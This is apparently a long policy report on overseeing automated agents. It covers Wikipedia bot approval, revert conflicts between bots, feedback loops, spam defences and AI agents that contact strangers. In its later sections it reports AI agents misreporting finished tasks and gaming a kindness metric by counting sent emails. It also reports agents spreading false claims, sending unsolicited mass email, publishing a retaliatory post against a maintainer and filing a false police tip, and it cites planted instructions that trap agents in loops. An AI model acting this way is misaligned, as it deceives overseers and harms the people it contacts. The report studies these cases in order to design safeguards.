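The existing procedure needs additions rather than a replacement. A request from an agent's operator should give reviewers enough information to settle the following points:

1. What exactly they are approving. The request should name the model and its version, and include the full prompt and the list of tools the agent can use. A change to any of these should trigger another trial. The bot policy has a precedent in its rule for bots with administrators' powers, whose operators have to watch them closely after code updates.
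2. What keeps the agent to its task. If an agent has permission to repair links, the code that submits its edits should reject any edit that changes something else. As with robots.txt, an instruction in the prompt is not enough.
3. How it performs on difficult pages. The trial should include disputed articles, misleading sources and pages with planted instructions. Reviewers need to check whether the sources support each change, which takes longer than checking that the page still displays properly.
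4. How often it is wrong, and who suffers. The operator should report the number of trial edits along with the number of mistakes, and editors should agree on an acceptable rate before the trial starts.
5. Who chooses the edits. If many customers can direct one agent, the policy's existing rules for bots under other users' direction are a good model. It is best for each edit to appear under the account of the person who asked for it. Otherwise the bot has to verify that person's identity on Wikipedia and disclose it publicly, usually in the note that accompanies the edit.
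6. Who answers complaints. This has to be a person who understands the task and can pause the agent, because a fluent apology from the agent itself settles nothing.
7. What happens after approval. Volunteers should keep checking a random sample of edits, and permission should expire unless somebody renews it. Under the 2024 policy, a bot loses its approval for inactivity only after both it and its operator have done nothing for two years.

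All of this takes volunteers' time, and an agent that saves editors ten hours a week adds to their work if they need twelve to check it. The operator can reduce the burden by starting with one narrow task and publishing a log of every edit with the source that supports it. If the volunteers still can't keep up, the Approvals Group would be right to refuse even an accurate agent.

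## Finding and ending conflicts and loops between automated agents

Reviewers approve bots one task at a time, so two approved bots can still undo each other's work. The clash may appear only months later, when another operator's bot reaches the same page. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so researchers can count how often one bot undid another. Two teams did this and drew nearly opposite conclusions, because an edit that undoes another can be part of a conflict or routine upkeep.

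### Counting reverts between bots

A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page. Researchers can find reverts without reading the text by computing a hash for each version, a short code that changes if even one character changes, and looking for versions whose hashes match.

Tsvetkova and colleagues applied this method to edits made from 2001 to 2010 on 13 language editions of Wikipedia and identified 1,549 bots. On the English edition, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a person reverted other people three times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese.

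Bots also reverted each other more slowly than people did. The typical gap between two bots' reverts was about a month, and some exchanges lasted years. Between people, the gaps clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. The researchers suggested that people react quickly because they get alerts about a few pages, whereas bots work through many articles in turn and have to limit their speed. Bots also tended to take turns reverting each other, whereas when two people clashed, one usually did most of the reverting.

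The same paper gives good reasons not to read too much into the figure of 105. Bots edit far more than people, and reverts make up a smaller share of their edits than of people's. The gap between the Portuguese and German editions disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of edits. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Wikidata took over those links in 2013, and the researchers believed that the conflict they had observed had since stopped.

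Geiger and Halfaker repeated the count for seven language editions and extended it to the end of 2016. They found 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another in an article. The table shows what the two bots in each case did on that article.

| Exchange on one article | Reverts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One revert, with no revert in return | 528,104 | 93.9% |
| One revert in each direction | 25,528 | 4.5% |
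| More than two reverts | 8,304 | 1.48% |

The median age of a reverted edit was 62 days, and 138 days on the English edition. If two programs were reacting to each other, most reverts should have drawn a response, usually within a shorter time.

To find out what the bots were doing, Geiger and Halfaker read page histories, approval requests and discussions for selected cases. They then used more than 60 text patterns to sort the whole collection by edit summary, the short note that accompanies an edit, and checked samples of the actual changes. Maintaining redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles.

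### How cooperation can look like conflict

A redirect is a page that sends the reader to another page. Some Wikipedia articles have dozens of them to cover alternative titles. In one case that Geiger and Halfaker traced, editors of the article on relations between Japan and the United States disagreed only about the punctuation between the two names in the title. In the steps below, title A has a hyphen, title B has a dash, and title C has a dash with spaces around it.

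1. In July 2008, an editor moves the article from A to B. Page A becomes a redirect to B.
2. In February 2009, another editor moves the article to C. A reader who opens A now goes to B and then to C, which is a double redirect.
3. Less than five hours later, a bot called Xqbot changes A so that it leads straight to C.
4. Seven months later, a third editor moves the article back to B. Page A now leads to C, which leads to B.
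5. A bot called DarknessBot changes A so that it leads straight to B.

Page A now has the same text as after step 1, so a program that compares hashes will record that DarknessBot reverted Xqbot. DarknessBot made 24 more such reverts within minutes, on other redirects to the same article. But both bots ran the same code for this job, so if Xqbot had reached page A first in step 5, it would have made the same change and undone its own edit.

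Other routine chores also lead bots to revert each other. When an administrator locks a page, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it when the lock expires. The two bots repeatedly revert each other on pages that administrators often lock. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 reverts between bots on the page where bots and people report suspected vandals. These reverts happen because other bots clear each report after an administrator has dealt with it.

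Shared chores probably also explain why exchanges between bots looked so even in the earlier study. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, while the table above gives counts of exchanges on a single article. Over the years, two bots that both repair redirects will undo each other's edits about equally often, on different pages and without a dispute on any of them.

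### Bots that really were in conflict

Mathbot updated lists of mathematics articles every day, writing each link in a long form that named the article twice. FrescoBot, which tidied links every month or two, shortened them to name the article once. Mathbot then restored the long form at its next update. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012 and produced 41 reverts. The two forms look identical to a reader, which may be why it took so long for anyone to notice. Mathbot's developer fixed the problem once somebody raised it.

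A conflict in July 2016 was much faster and did more damage. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, restored the missing part, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. The two did this 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 times across 15 pages. Throughout, Cyberbot II labelled its deletions "Rescuing 1 sources".

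Conflicting instructions can have the same effect as a bug. In 2009, editors decided to rename the category for Super Nintendo games. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new category but forgot to remove an old redirect, so another bot, RussBot, followed the redirect and moved them back. RussBot's developer noticed, removed the redirect and suggested a safeguard to Cydebot's developer.

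The bots' developers did not disagree about the result in any of these cases, but they did disagree about Mathbot's links to redirects and to disambiguation pages (pages that list several meanings of a name). Mathematics editors found the links useful, but Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged such links, and other bots kept replacing them. The dispute took two months and 17,500 words of discussion to settle. Mathbot then followed the guidelines in the main lists and kept separate lists elsewhere for the mathematics editors.

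### How much of the first study still stands

Geiger and Halfaker estimate that conflict accounts for at most 4% of reverts between bots in articles, and more probably about 0.5%. Reverts between bots were no more than 1% of bots' edits to articles, so even by the higher estimate, at most about four in 10,000 of those edits involved conflict.

The 0.5% is probably too low. It counts only reverts made within 180 days by pairs of bots with more than one revert on the same page. The researchers had labelled 1.39% of the reverts in English articles (about 3,400) as bot fights, but only 1,722 of those meet both conditions. Cleanup after a faulty bot, for example, can be left out because it may take just one revert per page.

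Their study is also not an exact repeat of the earlier one. About 41% of all the English reverts came from 2013, when Addbot removed the old language links. No other bot had a reason to restore those links, so including that year raises the share of reverts that drew no response. Both researchers had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, and Halfaker still did, but they published their data and code so that others could check the classification.

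The first study's counts and its finding about slow timing still stand, but most of what it counted was not fighting. Its broader claim that well-meant bots can undo each other's work for years is also correct, though the evidence for it is a handful of cases such as Mathbot and FrescoBot, not the average of 105. Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and settled every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, but this is partly because the researchers used editors' discussions to help them recognise conflicts. Operators on sites with fewer watchful volunteers may not get the same help.

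### Loops outside Wikipedia

A loop forms when a program's output comes back to it as input and sets it off again, which can happen with only one program. In 1993 Dick Depew wrote a bot called ARMM for Usenet, a network of discussion groups that is older than the web. The bot was meant to cancel posts from sites that allowed anonymous posting, but its test for such posts also matched its own control messages. According to *ARMM*, an entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the bot sent more than 200 messages to an administrators' group in one night at the end of March. Each message added more text to the subject line of the one before.

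Automatic e-mail replies can form a loop between strangers. Suppose two people are on holiday and each has software that answers every message with "I am away". One message between them starts an exchange that neither person is there to stop. If each message triggers two replies instead of one, the 20th round alone contains more than a million messages. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, an internet standard also known as RFC 3834, calls this "sorcerer's apprentice mode" and sets out several precautions:

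- Mark each automatic reply with a header called Auto-Submitted, and do not answer messages whose header marks them as automatic.
- Send the same absence notice to the same person no more than once in several days, with seven days as the default.
- Never reply to a message with an empty return address, which mail systems use for delivery failure notices.
- Send each reply to one recipient only.

The header works only if the other program also uses it. Martin (2015) tested a detector on about 100,000 e-mails and found that automatic messages are not always easy to recognise. The seven-day limit is more robust because it doesn't depend on the other program. If just one of the two holidaymakers' programs follows it, that program stops replying after its first notice and the exchange ends.

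Pricing software produced the best-known loop of this kind. In April 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies on Amazon for more than $1.7 million each. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the cause by watching the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. After *n* rounds the price was therefore

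starting price × (0.9983 × 1.270589)ⁿ ≈ starting price × 1.2684ⁿ.

The price rose by about 27% a round. Starting from $100, it would pass $23 million in 52 rounds, or just over seven weeks at one round a day. The rule also fits the prices Eisen recorded. By the end of his second day, the more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds bring the price almost exactly to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

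Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath probably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have it and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. But together, the rules multiplied the price by the product of the two numbers in each round of repricing. If that product is above 1, the price grows without limit, and if it is below 1, the price shrinks towards zero. If bordeebook's markup had been only 0.1%, the price would have slowly fallen.

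On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19, according to *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011). Somebody had corrected the price but apparently left the rules unchanged. A maximum price in either program would have ended the climb, even if neither seller knew about the other's rule.

### Loops and coordination failures among language-model agents

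A language-model agent runs in a loop by design. Its program sends the model a request, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop normally stops when the model signals that it has finished. If the model never does, the program can keep running indefinitely unless there is a separate limit.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit. Their tool traced the paths by which an agent could return to the same costly step, and a language model then discarded unlikely candidates. The researchers checked the remaining 74 by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The commonest kinds were these:

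| Kind of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error | 17 |
| Repeated use of tools | 16 |
| Conversation between agents with no limit on turns | 14 |

For example, when the model returned an empty answer in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the code added the request "Respond with a real output" and called the model again, with no limit on attempts. The conversation got longer each time, so every retry could cost more than the last.

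The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those searched, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how often agents loop. The researchers read the code without running it, so some of these loops may never have occurred in use. A check of alerts from two other methods also turned up seven more that the search had missed. Above all, the search could find only loops visible within one project. The loop between the two Amazon sellers' programs passed through Amazon's price list, so neither program needed to contain an endless loop, and nobody reading just one of them would have seen the problem.

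Live agents have looped too, though in the clearest case people set them up to do it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own e-mail accounts, chat access and computers, and had twenty researchers try to make them fail over two weeks. They made four attempts to start an endless loop with two of the agents, called Ash and Flux:

1. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
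2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file. Ash started two background programs that had no end condition and announced that the setup was complete.
3. Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects. Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
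4. The researcher told each agent to answer whatever the other posted and add a question. They were still going after at least nine days.

The nine-day exchange used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. At under 7,000 tokens a day it cost little, but nothing in the instructions would have stopped the agents from running faster. The agents also began designing a system for coordinating with each other, which nobody had requested. The researchers asked for an endless exchange, so the case is evidence that agents will keep one going, but it doesn't show how often one starts by accident. Shapira and colleagues also cite research in which planted instructions drove agents into endless loops more than 80% of the time.

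Flux, like ARMM, treated its own output as someone else's. Unlike a script, an agent can interpret what it reads, but this helped less than one might hope. Ash correctly explained what was happening to Flux and did nothing about it. When the researcher asked what would happen if ten files needed monitoring, Ash listed the waste and the difficulty of shutting everything down later, but left both background programs running and offered to build a larger version.

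Agents can also fail to coordinate by agreeing too easily. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents, in 66 configurations that covered three kinds of transaction and one kind of advice. They counted how often an agent dropped its assigned role and mirrored its partner, as when a customer's agent begins to talk like the seller's. This happened in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Advanced reasoning models still did it in 32.8%, and more reasoning effort did not lower the rate. The problem appeared in longer conversations, from about seven turns on. Requiring agents to reply in a fixed structure cut the rate to 9%.

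Counting reverts or repeated messages would miss echoing, because the conversation can look harmonious. To detect it, an operator has to compare the outcome with what each side's user asked for.

No one seems to have counted yet how often language-model agents undo each other's work on public pages. The conditions that produced the Wikipedia conflicts are all present, since different operators send agents to the same pages with different instructions and no shared plan. But hashes would find these conflicts less reliably, because two agents could rewrite a paragraph back and forth for weeks without ever producing the same version twice, whereas Mathbot restored its links character for character. A monitor for agents has to track which passage changed and what it asserted before and after.

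### Telling a conflict from routine work

Geiger and Halfaker found no formula that could separate conflict from upkeep using only the record of who edited what and when. Their approach does translate into a practical order of checks for an operator whose agent keeps changing something that another program changes back:

1. Look for reciprocation on the same page or item. A single revert with no response is usually upkeep. Totals for a pair of bots across a whole site are a poor guide.
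2. Measure the gaps. The conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker identified mostly involved reverts within minutes to days, while most upkeep came months or years after the original edit. A steady rhythm can also point to the cause, such as a daily update.
3. Read the actual change, and find out whether anything else happened in between. A person renamed the article before DarknessBot's edit. Nothing had changed between Mathbot's edits except what FrescoBot did. If each program has only the other's last action to react to, they are in a loop.
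4. Find out what the operators intended. Their task descriptions may be enough, but often somebody has to ask.

No single check settles every case, as the examples from Wikipedia show.

| Programs | Back and forth on one page? | Usual gap | What changed | Did the operators want the same result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect bots | Seldom | Months | Redirects followed a renaming | Yes |
| Bots that add and remove lock notices | Yes, if the page is often locked | 7 or 30 days | Notices followed the lock | Yes |
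| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Yes | A day to two months | One link, written two ways | Yes |
| AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II | Yes | A few hours | Part of a reference disappeared and returned | Yes |
| Mathbot and bots that corrected its links | Yes | Until the next update | Links to redirects came and went | No |

Checking only for reciprocation would wrongly flag the lock notices, and checking only for speed could miss FrescoBot, which took a month or more to respond. The third check separates the routine cases from the conflicts. What to do next depends on what the operators intended. If a bug is the cause, they should pause the faulty program, and if their instructions contradict each other, they should change one of them. If they want different results, their programs should leave the disputed pages alone until people decide.

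### Why an agent's own account is not enough

Cyberbot II's developer had written the summary "Rescuing 1 sources" in advance for edits that worked. It described the purpose of the edit, and the bug did not change it. Anyone monitoring the bot through its summaries would have seen 41 apparently successful rescues on a page where the bot was deleting references.

A language-model agent writes a new summary each time, which makes the summary more specific and persuasive, but it is not a measurement of what the agent did. Shapira and colleagues describe several agents that reported finishing a task when the state of the computer contradicted them. One agent, Ash, said it had deleted a researcher's details. It had removed the names from its stored files, but they were still in the conversation it was working from. After another researcher caught the discrepancy, Ash explained it accurately.

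The model may also base its summary on its planned edit, or on a tool's message that a command ran. Neither proves that the page is now correct. Separate code should therefore fetch the page after each edit, compare it with the previous version and store the difference beside the agent's summary, so that someone can check a sample. Geiger and Halfaker checked their own classification by sampling. They inspected 1% of the larger categories and 100 reverts from each smaller one, and found conflicts they had missed. The agent's summary is still useful, because a mismatch between it and the change is one of the clearest signs of a fault.

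### Ending a conflict and preventing the next one

The quickest protection is to limit how often an agent can restore its own edit. If another account undoes the edit, the agent may restore it once, then must leave the page alone and alert its operator. If AnomieBOT had followed this rule, its dispute with Cyberbot II would have ended after about 30 reverts instead of 396. However, references on 15 pages would have stayed broken until a person intervened, so the alert is as important as the limit. Bots that update notices or redirects need an exception because they are designed to undo old edits.

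This rule favours any program that doesn't follow it, so an operator who adopts it will sometimes lose to a faulty bot for a day. That is usually acceptable. Where even a day would do serious harm, such as on a page of medical advice, the alert should go to someone who can respond at once.

Loops also need limits that cover the whole path, because a cap on retries inside one tool won't stop a loop if the agent can call the tool again. Hou and colleagues recommend limits on turns, retries, time and the length of the stored conversation. An agent that sets prices or quantities also needs upper and lower limits on them. To avoid repeating ARMM's mistake, the program should recognise its own messages by account or message number before calling the model, rather than rely on the model to identify them.

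Agents that share a page or file can also conflict even when they don't disagree. If two agents open the same version and both save changes, the later save may erase the earlier one. The software can prevent this by sending the version number with the edit, so that the server refuses the edit if the page has changed since the agent opened it. The agent then has to read the new version and decide whether its change still makes sense. Resending the old text would start the kind of overwriting the check was meant to prevent.

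It also helps to confirm that a loop exists before shutting anything down. The experiment with Ash and Flux began after a false alarm, when their owner saw the agents answering each other in what looked like an endless loop, panicked and took Flux offline. In fact, a person had been prompting them to continue every few messages.

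## Letting agents contact people without producing spam

An agent that writes to a stranger takes up the stranger's time, even when it works as intended, whereas two agents caught in a loop mostly waste their operators' money. Email spammers have imposed on strangers in the same way for decades, so efforts to stop them are good evidence of which limits on unwanted messages work.

### Why spam pays

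Sending a million advertising letters by post costs between $250,000 and $1 million, so a company has good reason to choose recipients carefully. In 2008 a spammer could pay someone about $80 to deliver a million emails. At that price, the spammer has little reason to leave out people who won't want the message, even though each of them has to notice, judge and delete it.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how many recipients respond to spam. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers directed by one controller. Storm sent orders to those computers through relays. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and changed links in the orders passing through, so that some of the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. One site sold drugs such as Viagra, and the other offered an electronic postcard viewer, which on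 Storm's own site was malicious software.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The copy of the pharmacy showed an error at checkout, so the 28 "sales" were attempts to buy, one for every 12.4 million messages. They would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages, about a tenth of the going rate for sending them. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid little beyond their programmers' wages. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, and that the whole botnet could earn around $3.5 million a year from the campaign. They also warned against applying their rates to other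 campaigns, since 28 purchases are too few for a reliable estimate.

The study did not measure the burden on recipients, but it can be roughly estimated. If one in a hundred of the accepted pharmacy messages reached someone who spent two seconds on it, the campaign used about 460 hours of strangers' time, which the sender did not pay for, to make $2,732 in sales.

### Why the banks mattered more than the filters

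If a better filter halves the number of responses to spam, a spammer can make up the loss by sending twice as many messages. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for something that spammers could not replace as easily as blocked messages. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam in 2010 and traced the businesses behind sites selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They also made more than 100 purchases to find out who delivered the goods and who handled the money.

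Most of what a spammer needed was cheap. Domain names cost under a dollar each in bulk, and criminals could get 1,000 hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10. Finding a bank to process card payments for a shop advertised by spam was much harder. The 76 purchases with usable payment records went through 13 banks, and the researchers estimated that three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised. Getting a new merchant account took days or weeks. The researchers kept buying for another four months, and although many sellers changed banks, only one new bank appeared.

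Losing a bank hurts a spammer more than a better filter does because it cuts off income even from messages that reach an inbox. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to banks known to serve spammers. Investigators could update the list of those banks by making a few test purchases, faster than the sellers could open new accounts.

The researchers did not try this, and their 95% covers only three kinds of goods. Someone who uses spam to steal passwords needs no merchant account. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from heavy blows before. (The shutdown of the hosting company McColo in 2008 was one.)

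### From blocklists to complaint limits

Email providers fought spam mainly at the point of delivery. An early defence was the blocklist, a shared list of IP addresses that have sent spam. A mail server can check the list before it accepts a message. Blocklists work fast. Of the 40,864 hijacked computers whose delivery reports Kanich and colleagues saw, 81% appeared on one large blocklist. Most of those were already listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. But spammers had already adapted by moving from their own servers to botnets, which gave them a steady supply of new addresses.

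Filters that learn from word frequencies look at the text instead. Suppose half of all mail is spam. The word "Viagra" appears in 20% of spam and 0.1% of other mail, and "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of other mail. If a message contains both words, the odds that it is spam are

(0.20 ÷ 0.001) × (0.01 ÷ 0.10) = 200 × 0.1 = 20 to 1,

or about 95%. The calculation treats the words as independent, which they are not, but filters of this kind still worked well. They also learned from each user's mail, so a pharmacist's filter could give "Viagra" less weight.

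A spammer can exploit the same arithmetic. Adding two words that are each ten times as common in ordinary mail as in spam cuts the odds that the message is spam to 1 to 5, or a 17% chance. Spammers padded their messages with harmless text, misspelled suspicious words and varied the wording. Storm's orders included templates and lists of phrases, which each computer used to assemble a different message for every address.

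Even so, the large providers blocked nearly all of it. In the researchers' test accounts, about seven in 100,000 pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. The campaign continued partly because many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective defence.

A filter also needs to know who really sent a message, because email was designed without any check on the sender's address. Three standards now fill most of that gap:

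1. SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server compares the sender's IP address with the list.
2. DKIM adds a digital signature to each message, much like the signatures on agents' web requests. The receiving server gets the public key from the domain's records and checks that nobody has altered the signed parts.
3. DMARC connects these checks to the address that the reader sees. At least one of the two has to succeed for a matching domain. The domain's owner can ask other servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

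A message that passes all three checks can still be spam, just as a signed web request can come from a fraudster. But authentication gives providers a stable domain name they can attach a reputation to, based on how often recipients open, delete or report that domain's mail. A good reputation takes time to build, so it is harder to replace than an IP address.

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three standards. Google applies this to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Marketing mail must also offer one-click unsubscribe, and senders must keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. For a sender whose 5,000 daily messages all reach inboxes, that means fewer than 15 complaints a day.

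The complaint limit carries over to agents better than word filters do because it depends on whether people wanted the message, not on how it is worded. But it works only when one identifiable sender sends a lot of mail. One complaint about 100 messages is already a 1% complaint rate, but the sample is too small to mean much. And if 10,000 people let their agents send 20 emails a day from their personal accounts, the agents send 200,000 messages a day without any account coming near the bulk threshold.

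### Charging for messages in computing time

If spam exists because sending is nearly free, an obvious remedy is to make each message take some work to send. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring the sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each message, similar to those that Anubis sets for a website's visitors. A few seconds of computation would hardly matter to someone writing to a friend but would slow down someone writing to millions.

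Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that no single level of puzzle difficulty would stop spammers and still suit legitimate senders. They calculated how hard the puzzle must be to make spam unprofitable and how hard it must be to hold back spammers who use other people's computers, and got similar answers. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles that hard would stop many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of mail.

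Storm's pharmacy campaign sent an average of about 11,100 messages from each of 31,348 hijacked computers. If each message had required a ten-second puzzle, each computer would have spent about 31 hours solving them over the 26-day campaign, and the computers' owners would have paid for the electricity. A charity sending a newsletter to 100,000 subscribers from one processor would need more than 11 days to solve a puzzle for each message.

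The objection still seems to hold, since scrapers now solve git.kernel.org's puzzles about two million times a day. Puzzles might slow an agent that runs on its operator's own computer, but they would also slow its useful messages, and a well-funded operator would hardly notice the cost.

### When the sender means well

The nonprofit Sage runs the AI Village, where agents based on models from several companies share a group chat and pursue a new goal most weeks. Each agent has a computer and an email account. On 22 December 2025, the staff asked the agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week.

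AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes agents that sent hundreds of unsolicited emails, most of them thanking programmers and teachers for their work. A language model wrote the summary, so details may be wrong, but the piece also prints the original instruction. An act was supposed to count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents instead counted an email once Gmail reported it as sent and it appeared in the Sent folder. The summary gives a tally of 157 acts by Christmas Day and mentions one confirmed positive response.

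One of the emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's public logs. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote six paragraphs about his career. Pike was furious. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop" to the thank-you email he received.

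Few past spam defences would have caught these messages. The agents sent them from ordinary Google accounts and at a human pace. They wrote each one for its recipient, in words common in ordinary mail, and disclosed that an AI was writing. They weren't selling anything, so defenders couldn't have stopped them by cutting off the bank that handled their payments.

Price would not have deterred them either. Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, puts the project's running costs at around $10,000 a month. That figure is later and covers a larger group of agents, but if the week in December cost a quarter as much and produced several hundred emails, each email cost a few dollars. That is more than a company pays to post an advertising letter, and tens of thousands of times what a spammer paid per email in 2008.

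Fluent writing can even take up more of the recipient's time. Anyone can dismiss a subject line about Viagra in a second, but a reader may read several paragraphs of a personal letter before realizing that no person wrote it. It is less clear how much more often people respond to messages that seem personal. Storm's postcard spam drew visits about 1.5 times as often as its pharmacy spam, but the two campaigns also offered very different things.

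The agents were not always truthful, despite their good intentions. A few weeks earlier, four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, promoting first a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and then a puzzle game. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found that most of the emails contained false claims. One charity, Heifer International, had declined the tool. An agent told the others that this refusal was a sign Heifer had validated the tool, and dozens of emails later, another agent was telling people that Heifer was deploying it globally. The agents also invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

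A person reviewing one of these emails might well have found it plausible, because the error was in a fact, not in the tone. Operators whose agents share notes should therefore have the agents check each claim against the original message before repeating it to outsiders.

The most troubling case for the future is an accurate, polite email that is still unwelcome. If a million people each have an agent that sends one thank-you note a year to the same famous programmer, the programmer gets about 2,700 notes a day, even though each operator has shown restraint.

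### Work that volunteers didn't ask for

An agent can also take up a stranger's time by offering help. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, saw that the account was an AI agent and rejected the contribution. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program behind the agent that edited Wikipedia without approval. Willison (2026) recounts that it responded by linking to a blog post it had written that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

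In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in every code contribution, to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had set this task aside for beginners, and describing it had taken him longer than doing it would have. Reviewing a beginner's work may produce a regular contributor, but the same effort is largely wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided not to accept the improvement from anyone because it was too fragile.

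About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to the agent's post but not to his account. His count was informal, but it suggests that an agent's fluent complaint can harm someone who declined its help.

Nobody has established whether a person told the agent to attack Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cautions that people have previously passed off their own activity as that of agents. The operator later came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. Shambaugh reports that the operator had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did, and had left it running for six days after the post appeared. A responsible operator would have paused the agent on the first day, whether or not a person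 had asked for the post.

Security reports take even more work to judge. The volunteers behind curl, a free data-transfer program included in many devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. By mid-2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that about a fifth of the year's reports looked like worthless machine-written text and only about one in twenty described a real flaw. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. At the low end, the team spent about 30 person-hours on reports for every real flaw it found.

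The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Like the approach Levchenko and colleagues proposed for spam, this removes the sender's reward instead of trying to recognise the sender's text. It also removes the reward for careful researchers, some of whom use AI well. In autumn 2025, Stenberg had welcomed a long list of possible faults that the researcher Joshua Rogers found with AI tools, and it led to dozens of fixes. Better models should produce fewer false reports, but people would still need to read a flood of correct ones and fix the faults they describe.

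Another way to protect volunteers is to limit how much each person may submit. If a website where researchers post their papers accepted only two a month from each person, a few prolific people could not take up a large share of the moderators' time. But the total could still grow as more people submitted one or two papers each.

### Before an agent writes to a stranger

The strictest policy requires consent, so an agent writes only to people who have asked to hear from it or written to it first. This would have prevented the entire thank-you campaign, but it also prevents messages that people would welcome, such as a warning that a shop's website is exposing its customers' card numbers. A workable compromise is to treat a published contact address as consent for its stated purpose. An agent could then send a question about a product to a shop's sales address, but it could not write to an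 address it had extracted from a code change.

Some recipients have stated what contributions they will accept. Scientific Python, a community of scientific software projects, publishes sample policies that others can adopt. Under one of them, people should discuss an AI-generated contribution before submitting it, and autonomous agents may not contribute. An agent should look for such a policy before offering help, just as it checks robots.txt before opening a page.

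A limit on first contacts caps the damage when an agent misjudges what people want. It has to cover the whole fleet, for the same reason that a limit on page requests does. Two of the AI Village agents wrote separately to Heifer International, and two of its employees each had to write a refusal. If the agents had shared a record of whom the fleet had already contacted, only one employee would have had to reply.

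The limit should also be in code that the model can't change. Scientific Python's policies bind only agents that read them, and the operator's description, copied on Longterm Wiki, shows that a separate machine and separate accounts do little to restrain an agent that may publish whatever it likes. Restricting the agent's email account isn't enough either. As Willison points out, an agent with free use of a browser can sign up for another account, and it can also reach people through web forms, as a Claude model did when it sent a false tip to a police website. The main argument against a numerical limit is that it ignores the value of each message. A limit of ten emails a day permits ten pointless ones and blocks an urgent eleventh, so a person should be able to grant exceptions.

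Every message should name the person or organisation responsible for it and give a contact address that a person checks. The email to Pike was open about coming from an AI, but it was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project. A named operator receives the complaints and has a reputation to lose. However, a private person may attract a lot of abuse for a small mistake, especially if the agent has annoyed someone famous. A company that provides agents can reduce that risk by putting its own name on the messages and keeping a private record of which customer sent each one.

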